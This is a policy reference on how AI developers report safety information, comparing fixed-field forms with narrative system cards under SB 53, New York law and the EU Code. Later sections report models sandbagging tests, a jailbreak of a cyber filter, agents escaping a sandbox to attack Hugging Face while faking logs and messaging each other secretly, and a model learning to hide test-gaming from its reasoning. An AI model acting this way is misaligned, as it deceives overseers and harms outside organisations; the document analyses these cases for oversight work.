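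Share prices didn't react when the reports came out. Cohen and colleagues conclude that investors weren't paying attention, although both documents were public. Some traders may have compared them. *Attentive Options Traders* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that larger changes in annual reports were followed by changes in options prices consistent with traders buying protection against a fall in the share price.

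This is the best evidence that narrative can carry comparable information, but both reports come from the same company, which holds the writer's habits constant. If Birch usually calls its security "industry-leading" and one year calls it "appropriate", a reader may learn more from that change than from any comparison with Alder. Comparing a company's reports over time also requires the company to keep the same structure from year to year. System cards are less suitable because a developer may write a largely new document for each model and change the tests at the same time.

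Safety frameworks are better suited to comparison, since a company revises the same document over several years. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available public version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments.

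Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. These accounts omitted 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they named the general kind of commitment but not what had happened to it. They described only about a third of the changes clearly. They omitted or described only vaguely 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions.

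Google DeepMind once defined a danger threshold for AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The revised threshold referred only to "historical rates", without a number or a baseline period. Yet the company described its capability levels as "sharpened" when it announced the revision.

Whether an account was written as prose or as an itemised list made little difference. Prose accounts left 70% of changes unclear and lists left 61%, a gap that could easily be chance with only eight revisions to compare. Lists with more items tended to leave fewer changes unclear. A redline, which is a copy of the document with every edit marked, worked better. In one revision with five material changes, Anthropic's redline marked all five, while its written changelog and version history, taken together, omitted or were unclear about two.

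Language models did much of the coding for this study, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with the final codes on whether an account had clearly announced a change or only hinted at it. The 64% figure depends on that distinction, so the 30% figure for changes that companies didn't mention at all is safer. Leaving out a change doesn't prove that a company meant to hide it. The people who write a changelog may describe the broad themes of a revision without listing every sentence that changed.

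Revisions also affect comparisons between companies. Since January 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Naver have together made 239 material changes to their frameworks. The scores Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025 therefore apply to documents that several companies have since replaced. Anyone comparing Alder's framework with Birch's should first check which version of each they have.

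Readers can't always compare a company's document with its earlier versions. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced with different text while keeping the same web address or version label. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

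## Can a regulator check whether a report is true?

Reports that are easy to compare can still be false. A regulator can check whether a report is complete, whether it contradicts itself or the company's earlier reports, whether it matches data from other sources, and whether someone else can repeat the work and get the same result. A report can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

| Check | What a fixed field allows | What a narrative allows |
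|---|---|---|
| Is it complete? | Software finds an empty box, but nobody sees a fact that has no box | A reader needs a list of what should be there, but may notice a hole in the story |
| Is it consistent? | Software adds up totals and flags sudden changes | Someone has to find two passages that conflict |
| Does it match outside data? | An inspector compares one figure with one record | An inspector needs the company to have named dates, systems or quantities |
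| Can someone repeat the work? | Only if the form has fields for the method | Only if the company chose to describe the method |

Fixed fields make the first two checks easy, because software can do them and no AI expertise is needed. The other two need evidence from outside the report, whatever its format.

### Automatic checks on bank reports

US banks file a quarterly "call report", a standard form covering their loans, deposits, income and capital. Software checks the figures when a bank submits them. Some checks are arithmetic, such as whether total assets equal liabilities plus equity, and a bank has to correct a report that fails one. Other checks flag unusual figures, such as a type of lending that doubles in three months. The bank can keep an unusual figure but has to explain it in writing.

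These tests can't detect a wrong figure that is consistent with the rest of the report. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to a builder who is about to go bankrupt, and it records the loan as sound. Its figures for assets, income and capital will all agree with each other, because the bank calculated them using the same wrong value for the loan.

The books of the First National Bank of Keystone, in West Virginia, included about $515 million in loans that the bank didn't own. Examiners discovered this in 1999 by asking the companies that collected the loan payments, and the bank closed that September.

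The EU's Model Documentation Form would allow similar arithmetic. The imaginary developer from the start of this reference ran 50,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, drew 1.4 kilowatts, the run used about 151,000 megawatt-hours. Software could flag an entry of 15,000 megawatt-hours. But if the company halved its figures for computation, chip time and energy together, the three figures would still be consistent.

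### Checking a real system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how much a table of results helps a reader check that reported figures are consistent. OpenAI tested this coding model, released in February 2026, on 15 simulated network attacks. It passed 12 according to the table, which matches the reported 80%. The 47% reported for an older model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, matches the table only if four scenarios with no result count as failures. Its pass rate would be 64% over the 11 scenarios with results.

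The table also contradicts the text beneath it. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved a scenario called Leaked Token, but the table shows that this model failed it and GPT-5.2-Codex passed. The reported percentages match the table, so the mistake is probably in the sentence. The mistake is harmless, but a reader with only the sentence could not have noticed it.

### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest of the most important claims to compare with outside records, and the hardest to reproduce. Purchase orders and electricity bills can roughly confirm how many chips a company had and how heavily it used them, but not what it used them for. A company that used half its chips for training and half to serve customers could have the same bills as one that used them all for training.

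A regulator could check whether a report is true using logs of which jobs ran on which chips, but the company holds those logs. Without them, outsiders have to estimate, and their estimates can be far off.

Repeating a whole training run as a check would be too expensive. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the imaginary company's run would cost $216 million. For about $2.4 million, an inspector could instead load a saved copy of the partly trained model, repeat one randomly chosen day of training and compare the result with the next saved copy. A match would be good evidence that the day's training took place as described, but not that the company had declared all its training runs.

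### Test scores

How easily an outsider can repeat a test depends mainly on who has the questions. CVE-Bench is a public test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in web applications. OpenAI reported a score of 90% and gave the version it used, the type of prompt and the number of attempts. It also disclosed that technical problems had limited it to 34 of the 40 challenges, but it didn't list the six it left out. Someone who ran all 40 could get a score from about 77% to 92% without contradicting OpenAI's result.

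A test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A uses 20 problems that delayed OpenAI's research. Outsiders can't run it without the company's code and records.

Repeating a test can also confirm a score other than the one the developer used to make its decision. On one biology test, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions, which lowered its score. OpenAI said it counts such responses as successes when it decides internally whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anyone who reran the test with ordinary scoring would therefore not get the score OpenAI used for that decision.

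The model itself can also distort test results. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. If a model does this consistently, a second tester will get the same misleading score as the first.

The same card shows why independent testing is still worth having. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal jailbreaks", methods for reliably bypassing the system that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests. They found six complete ones, or one for every 229 hours, and OpenAI concluded that bypassing the system took a high level of effort. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

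These results aren't directly comparable. The institute's method succeeded on 78% of the test prompts with up to 200 attempts at each, and the institute had already worked with earlier models in the series. But a regulator who had seen only the company's own campaign would have been more reassured than the evidence justified. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing both.

### Security claims

Claims about security are usually the hardest to check. OpenAI said it protects its model weights with access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, and monitoring, but gave no quantities. The passage refers to the weights behind "ChatGPT agent", a product from July 2025, so OpenAI probably copied it from an earlier card. All of it may be true, but an inspector would have little to test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's safety framework,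 similarly argued that nobody could judge a level of security from such general principles.

A few fixed fields would make a report easier to check. If a company reported that 40 employees could copy its weights, an inspector could count the accounts in the access logs. Hiring specialists to try to break in is the closest thing to repeating a security test. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better team might have got in.

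Sometimes the best outside evidence comes from the party that was harmed. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face found that the models had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers. A form with a field for whose data was affected would have made this clear.

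### What do the laws add?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe the logic of California's law. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. The law is much stronger on disclosure than on checking.

California and New York ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They also ban large developers from making such statements about how they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere belief in an absurd conclusion wouldn't be enough.

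The ban is easier to apply to specific statements than to vague ones. If a company reports a test score of 30% and its logs record 60%, the statement is false, and the remaining question is whether the error was honest and reasonable. If the company writes that its safeguards are "robust", almost no evidence could prove that false. The ban also doesn't reach every fixed field, since a wrong list of supported languages has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

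Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing. But these requirements apply only to material the company wrote down, so under a broad heading it can avoid them by leaving an awkward paragraph out of the original.

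The EU Code's ten-year rule on keeping documents covers more, including detailed descriptions of the tests and safeguards. Signatories must also use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. In California and New York, a large developer only has to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so it can lawfully report that none did.

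The EU also has much stronger powers to investigate. If a company's documents don't settle a question, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

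SB 53 gives the state no comparable right to test a model, and only the attorney general can sue for its penalties. The attorney general can issue subpoenas under general investigative powers. Under its 2024 proposal, BIS could have kept sending incomplete answers back to a company until the company filled the gaps.

These powers are little help with an experiment that officials have never heard of. An employee may be the only person able to reveal it, so SB 53's whistleblower protections are important for making reports complete. The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls the protections "robust".

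### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. California's law penalises large developers for not following their frameworks, so OpenAI could have faced a financial penalty if the allegation was correct.

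OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, including "High" and "Critical". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The row for that level has separate columns for the risk and for the safeguards:

- The safeguards column includes the instruction to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards are for a model that works against its developer, for example by deceiving it or sabotaging its research.
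- The risk column describes a model that gets around OpenAI's technical controls, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". That means the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

The Midas Project read the instruction as written and concluded that OpenAI needed the safeguards because the model was High. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the system card, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions.

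The text better supports the Midas Project's reading, though not decisively. The safeguards column contains other conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could easily have put autonomy there too. But the column's heading describes the safeguards as specific to the risk, and the only risk in that row that involves a misaligned model also mentions autonomy.

The problem was visible in April 2025, before there was any dispute, when the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode took a firmer view after the release, writing that the documents didn't look ambiguous, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

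Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it also had to be right that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and its evidence for that was thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this ability and had relied on substitutes, such as the TerminalBench benchmark, and on the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule the ability out, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

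The system card has evidence on both sides. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre found that the model was still making new discoveries after tens of hours of work. But the model completed none of the realistic multi-stage attacks that Irregular, a security company, gave it. In other tests by Irregular, it often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to.

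OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two capabilities inconsistently. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity, despite lacking definitive evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. But when it lacked evidence of long-range autonomy, it treated the model as not having that capability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have been necessary on its own reading of the framework.

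OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but it reviewed the activity afterward and acknowledged that this would not adequately protect against the risks of internal deployment. The argument over the framework was therefore still relevant despite this monitoring.

The good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements that it had complied. It wouldn't necessarily protect the release, because failing to follow a framework and making a false statement about it are separate violations. A court would still have to decide what the framework required.

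No court has done so. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 it had announced no finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. After the Hugging Face attack, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). That attack involved later, experimental models, so it doesn't settle the February dispute.

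### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a second allegation in September that required much less interpretation. OpenAI had committed in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign risk tiers. The system cards for its next three major releases, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, gave no tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026).

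OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices align with the regulations. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, one of the four risks in the newer one.

A tier is a coded choice, even though OpenAI, not the state, wrote the list of tiers. Anyone can see that three cards have no tiers. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, but that would only partly excuse the omission, because SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework.

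### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and the company's wider safety practices. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law as grounds, but not SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so it would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

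Even so, several of the allegations are about whether OpenAI's reports were true. The state claims that the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while its agents had been escaping for weeks. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. If so, even honest staff couldn't have filled in a form accurately in the meantime.

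According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. This is the state's clearest evidence about whether disclosures are complete. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rule, which covers a loss of control only if someone died or was injured. Pho reported that state senator Scott Wiener thinks it was a mistake that the law didn't cover the attack. A field for "number of times you lost control of a model this quarter" would have produced a figure much earlier, provided the form defined losing control.

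Follow-up powers also have limits. California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The state still has to prove these allegations.

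By early December 2026, 11 months after it took effect, SB 53 had led to two public accusations and no announced penalty. The attorney general's formal investigation, announced in September, was into the Hugging Face attack.

### Are false numbers easier to prove than false explanations?

The case for precise fields is that they give a company fewer ways to argue about what it meant. The two Midas Project allegations support this. Readers could tell just by looking that the tiers were missing, while the argument over the misalignment safeguards depended on how two columns of a table related to each other.

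A precise question can still get an answer that is hard to check. If a form had asked, "Does the model have long-range autonomy?", OpenAI would presumably have entered "no". That answer would have looked more definite than the system card but contained less evidence. It would also have been very hard to prove false, because OpenAI had no agreed test and no score that counted as a yes.

The case for narrative is that readers can spot a weak inference only if the company explains its reasoning. Critics could attack OpenAI's conclusion because OpenAI had disclosed its substitute tests, its doubts about them and the results that pointed the other way, all of which the "no" alone would have hidden. But a company can also write an explanation that hides its doubts, and it has some incentive to do so after seeing critics use a competitor's candour against that competitor.

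A company can also draw a weak inference without making a false statement. If it explains its reasoning honestly and the reasoning is poor but not unreasonable, the good-faith exception may protect it. A regulator could still use the explanation to decide which logs to request and which tests to repeat.

The case for precision is therefore strongest for a framework's commitments, which state in advance what a company will do. OpenAI could have written that the safeguards apply to any model rated High for cybersecurity that scores above a stated level on a named test. Readers could then have checked the score against the rule in February. They would still have needed an explanation of whether the test was a good measure of autonomy.

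## Which format reveals risks that nobody anticipated?

Readers may not learn of a new danger because the report has no place for it, or because no rule requires the company to send a report at all. Free text helps only with the first problem, since a company with no duty to report an event may file nothing, whatever the format.

### Is there a place for it?

Suppose a model that writes banking software puts the same subtle mistake into thousands of programs, and the banks lose $5 billion over two years. The model's developer learns of this before anyone else. Where could the developer report it?

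The catch-all question in the Commerce proposal would have given the developer an obvious place to report the mistake. But such a question collects only what a company already knows and considers relevant. An employee in a hurry can write "nothing further", and BIS would struggle to prove that the employee should have known the mistake was worth mentioning.

The EU Code goes further by making the company look for risks. Besides assessing the four risks named in the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues, the company must compile its own list of others, starting from five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples include economic security and the concentration of power. The company then considers how fast each risk could spread, whether anyone could reverse the harm and which characteristics of the model might cause it. The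 banks' losses should at least appear on the company's initial list.

To help with this search, the Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors that can make a model dangerous, and states that the lists are incomplete. One of the tendencies is "colluding" with other AI models, which may have seemed far-fetched in July 2025. A year later, OpenAI's agents were leaving one another secret messages. Imaginative drafters can evidently anticipate more risks than a typical form would cover.

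However, a risk found in this search counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A company might leave the banks' losses out of its Model Report, reasoning that all software has bugs and so the losses aren't specific to capable models. It would have to keep records of how it made key decisions like this one, and the AI Office could ask to see them.

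California and New York leave the least room for reporting unanticipated risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, sets several conditions for a "catastrophic risk." The harm must come from a single incident, but the banks' losses came from thousands of small ones. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaped control, and this model only made a mistake. The developer could add a paragraph about this risk, but none of the ten framework headings would require one.

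California's annual review of definitions won't necessarily fix this. The Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it has no duty to review "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". New York's office can recommend updates to any part of its act in the yearly reports that begin in 2028.

### The break-ins of 2026

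Between July and September 2026, four large developers disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests.

In the first case, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models were in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

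Pho reported in Mission Local that, according to the evaluator METR, the agents also hid some of what they were doing by faking parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board they used to communicate, and 700 joined the attack.

Anthropic described four cases of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar case in August, according to CNN, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express.

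Researchers had warned for years that a model might break out of a test. But whether companies had to report such a breakout depended on definitions that legislators had written before it happened. This table applies those definitions to the OpenAI case.

| Trigger | Does the attack on Hugging Face meet it? |
|---|---|
| State laws: access to or theft of weights that results in death or injury | No. The accounts mention neither stolen weights nor an injury |
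| State laws: harm from a catastrophic risk | No. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| State laws: loss of control that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but the accounts mention no injury |
| State laws: a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Arguably |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | Probably, with a report due within five days |

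Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

This is clearly right for the first three triggers, but the fourth is harder. The law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's report that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, and faking activity logs looks like a deceptive way to subvert monitoring. The remaining condition is that the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Reasonable people could disagree about whether that was true of models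 that had just attacked another company on their own. METR's findings came out in late August, after Snow had spoken.

New York's definitions are the same, so its law would probably have led to the same argument if it had been in force. Its 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped, because it applies only to events that meet those definitions.

Anthropic's four cases are easier to classify because the company found no attempt at concealment in any of them, so the deception trigger doesn't apply. A developer therefore has less to report in California when its model attacks a third party's systems openly than when the model also falsifies its logs.

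The EU Code fits these events much better. Its incident duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release, and cover serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody was injured. Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Pho. If OpenAI knew its model was involved, it seems the company should have reported the hijacking to the AI Office. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one. The Act's own definition of a serious incident has no separate category for cyberattacks, so Meta, which didn't sign the Code, may have had less to report.

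If Hugging Face had blocked the agents before they got in, this would probably have been a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A company must take near misses into account when it assesses its risks, and it may have to update its Model Report because of one. But even the Code doesn't require an incident report about a near miss alone.

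Under BIS's proposal, an incident would not have triggered a report. The attack became public in mid-July, around the quarterly notification date. If BIS had sent its questions immediately, OpenAI would have had until mid-August to answer, and BIS would have learned of the attack only if one of the questions covered it.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, might have worked better than its successor, SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. It defined a safety incident as an event that increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request, even if nobody had been hurt.

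### How the facts came out

There was no duty to report the attack. The public learned about it because the victim noticed it and OpenAI then chose to disclose its part. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate, and their written report covered hidden messages and faked logs. No legislature had thought to put these on a form, so the report is good evidence that free text can reveal risks nobody anticipated.

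The investigators' account also shows how a company can shape a narrative. OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. As a result, the account covers the agents' actions in much more detail than the company's.

Once OpenAI's case was public, other developers looked for similar ones. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that they quickly found incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The evidence was presumably already in the companies' records. A yes/no question, such as "has any of your models reached an outside system during a test?", might have prompted the search earlier. Fixed fields can therefore help even with new risks, since a question can make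 people look for something they would never have mentioned unprompted. But someone has to think of the question, and in this case the first narrative account came before it.

### When the trigger is a number

A company can also escape reporting because its model is too small. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026) added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computation had typically been too high.

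According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training. California and New York add the stages together, so if Kaplan had counted only the initial run, some of the models might still have passed the threshold. A reply to the post pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more.

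Consider a developer that has one model above the threshold and then releases a better one that took only 8 × 10^25 operations. The company is still a frontier developer, but the new model isn't a frontier model. In California:

- The company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the new model.
- If the new model kills someone, the law only "encourages" an incident report.
- The quarterly summaries don't have to cover the company's internal use of it.
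- The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk largely doesn't apply, because the definition of that risk mentions only frontier models.

The company may publish a system card anyway, as Anthropic does. But readers would be wrong to think the law requires it, and the company could legally stop. Outsiders, whose estimates have been too high, might also accuse a company of failing to publish a report that the law never required. The state laws have no field for training compute, and Kaplan supplied the information in an essay about how to slow AI development.

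The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the new model would still be above it, but that margin may not last. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 2^(27/8), or about 10, in the 27 months between September 2024, when BIS published its proposal, and Kaplan's statement. A developer could then match a 10^26-operation model from September 2024 with about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold.

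BIS's second reporting trigger, for large computing clusters, was a partial safeguard. The smallest cluster that met the threshold could perform 8 × 10^25 operations in a little over nine days. A company acquiring such a cluster would have had to notify BIS even if it never used 10^26 operations on a single model, and BIS could then have asked about the company's models.

Until recently, researchers worried more about the opposite problem, that thresholds would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. A threshold could have both problems at once, covering dozens of inefficient models that pose little danger while missing an efficient one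 that is dangerous. Raising it would reduce the paperwork but make the efficient model easier to miss.

Compute can still be useful. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that it should serve only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that regulators should update the thresholds and add other measures. Choosing those measures is difficult. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models skills such as writing code, so a model could become much better at hacking without any change in its pretraining loss.

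### Who else could report?

Matias and Zhang argue that New York should consider how independently a model acts, where people use it and which tools it can control, not just its size. A small model that can run commands on a hospital's computers may deserve more attention than a large one that only writes text.

They also want reports from the whole chain of companies that supply and use a model. When a developer releases the weights for anyone to download, it usually can't see what happens next. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that a publicly available model could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, the model's developer might learn about it from the news. A hospital or an internet provider would probably notice first, but the frontier laws don't require either to report it.

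New York will let members of the public report incidents, but only those that meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Matias and Zhang also think the act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Their remedies include making reports less burdensome to file and developing the first standards for incident reports.

A wider system would have drawbacks. Handling 40,000 incident reports a year requires a very different office from handling four, and many of the 40,000 would describe ordinary software faults. Standards would help officials sort the reports, but any standard written now would reflect the incidents people already know about, so reporters would still need somewhere to describe other kinds.

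### An unrequested warning from Google

In October 2026, Google published a warning that no form required. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can read it to see whether a model is cheating, for example by editing a programming test in order to pass it, like the model in the imaginary narrative at the start of this reference. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, Google accidentally penalized the model when its written reasoning showed such shortcuts, and the model mostly learned to stop mentioning them.

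In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

This is alarming because a developer who counts only the cases that the model mentions can miss a rise in cheating. Suppose the model cheated 1,000 times at the start and mentioned it in 888 cases. If cheating then rose by 26%, to 1,260 cases, the model would have mentioned about 801 and concealed 459, so the developer's count would have fallen by 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 26% describes features of the solutions, not a count of shortcuts.

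The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model, but Google compared it with a similar run without the pressure on the model's reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that second run, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the change.

No rule had a field for what Google disclosed, the share of shortcuts a model doesn't mention. The closest request is in the EU Code, which Google has signed. In it, Samwald and colleagues say companies should report changes such as a model's reasoning becoming harder for people to follow. But that item concerns the model in the Model Report, and Google ran its experiment on a different model, so the Code probably didn't require the disclosure.

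Prescribed headings may still have helped. The passage is in the loss-of-control chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Both the Code and the state laws require companies to assess loss of control, so a researcher with an interesting result had an obvious place to put it. Google also had a reason to publicise the result, because it supports the company's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Publishing it made Google look careful, and Google only had to admit a mistake in a minor experiment. The disclosure is weaker evidence that a company would volunteer the same finding about its best-selling model.

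The warning was also easy to miss because it appears more than 90 pages into the report, in section 3.4.5.2. Cheng quoted it on LessWrong four days after publication, so at least one outsider found it quickly. But a regulator who used software to collect only release dates and test scores would have missed it.

Cheng gives another example of something a form would have missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make the reasoning less reliable as a warning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for this ability didn't exist yet, so a form from that time couldn't have had a field for the score. A narrative report would have revealed the ability only if someone at Google had noticed it without the test.

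### Deaths that reporters coded as something else

Older reporting systems have much longer records. When a medical device may have harmed someone in the United States, the manufacturer sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a report with free text and a coded choice, such as death, injury or malfunction.

Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, used software to search the text of reports filed up to April 2020 for words suggesting that a patient had died. It found 290,141, and reporters had coded 52% of them as deaths. The researchers estimated that the patient had also died in about 23% of the others, or roughly 31,600 reports. About one in six of the deaths they identified was therefore filed under another code or none.

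The FDA has to review every report coded as a death, but not every report in the other categories. Some reporters may have chosen "malfunction" because they believed the device hadn't caused the death, and others because that category attracts less attention.

Death is an anticipated risk, and the form had a category for it, yet the coded data still missed thousands of cases. The free text made it possible to find them, but some were found only when somebody searched for them years later. An AI incident form with a menu of incident types would also need a free-text description, because a company could code an attack on a stranger's computers as a "testing error", and officials could learn what had happened only from the description.

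### Why pilots write to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

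The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others describe a problem in their own words and send the account to NASA, which removes the names before sharing it. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish pilots. The aviation regulator also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system had received more than two million reports by the early 2020s.

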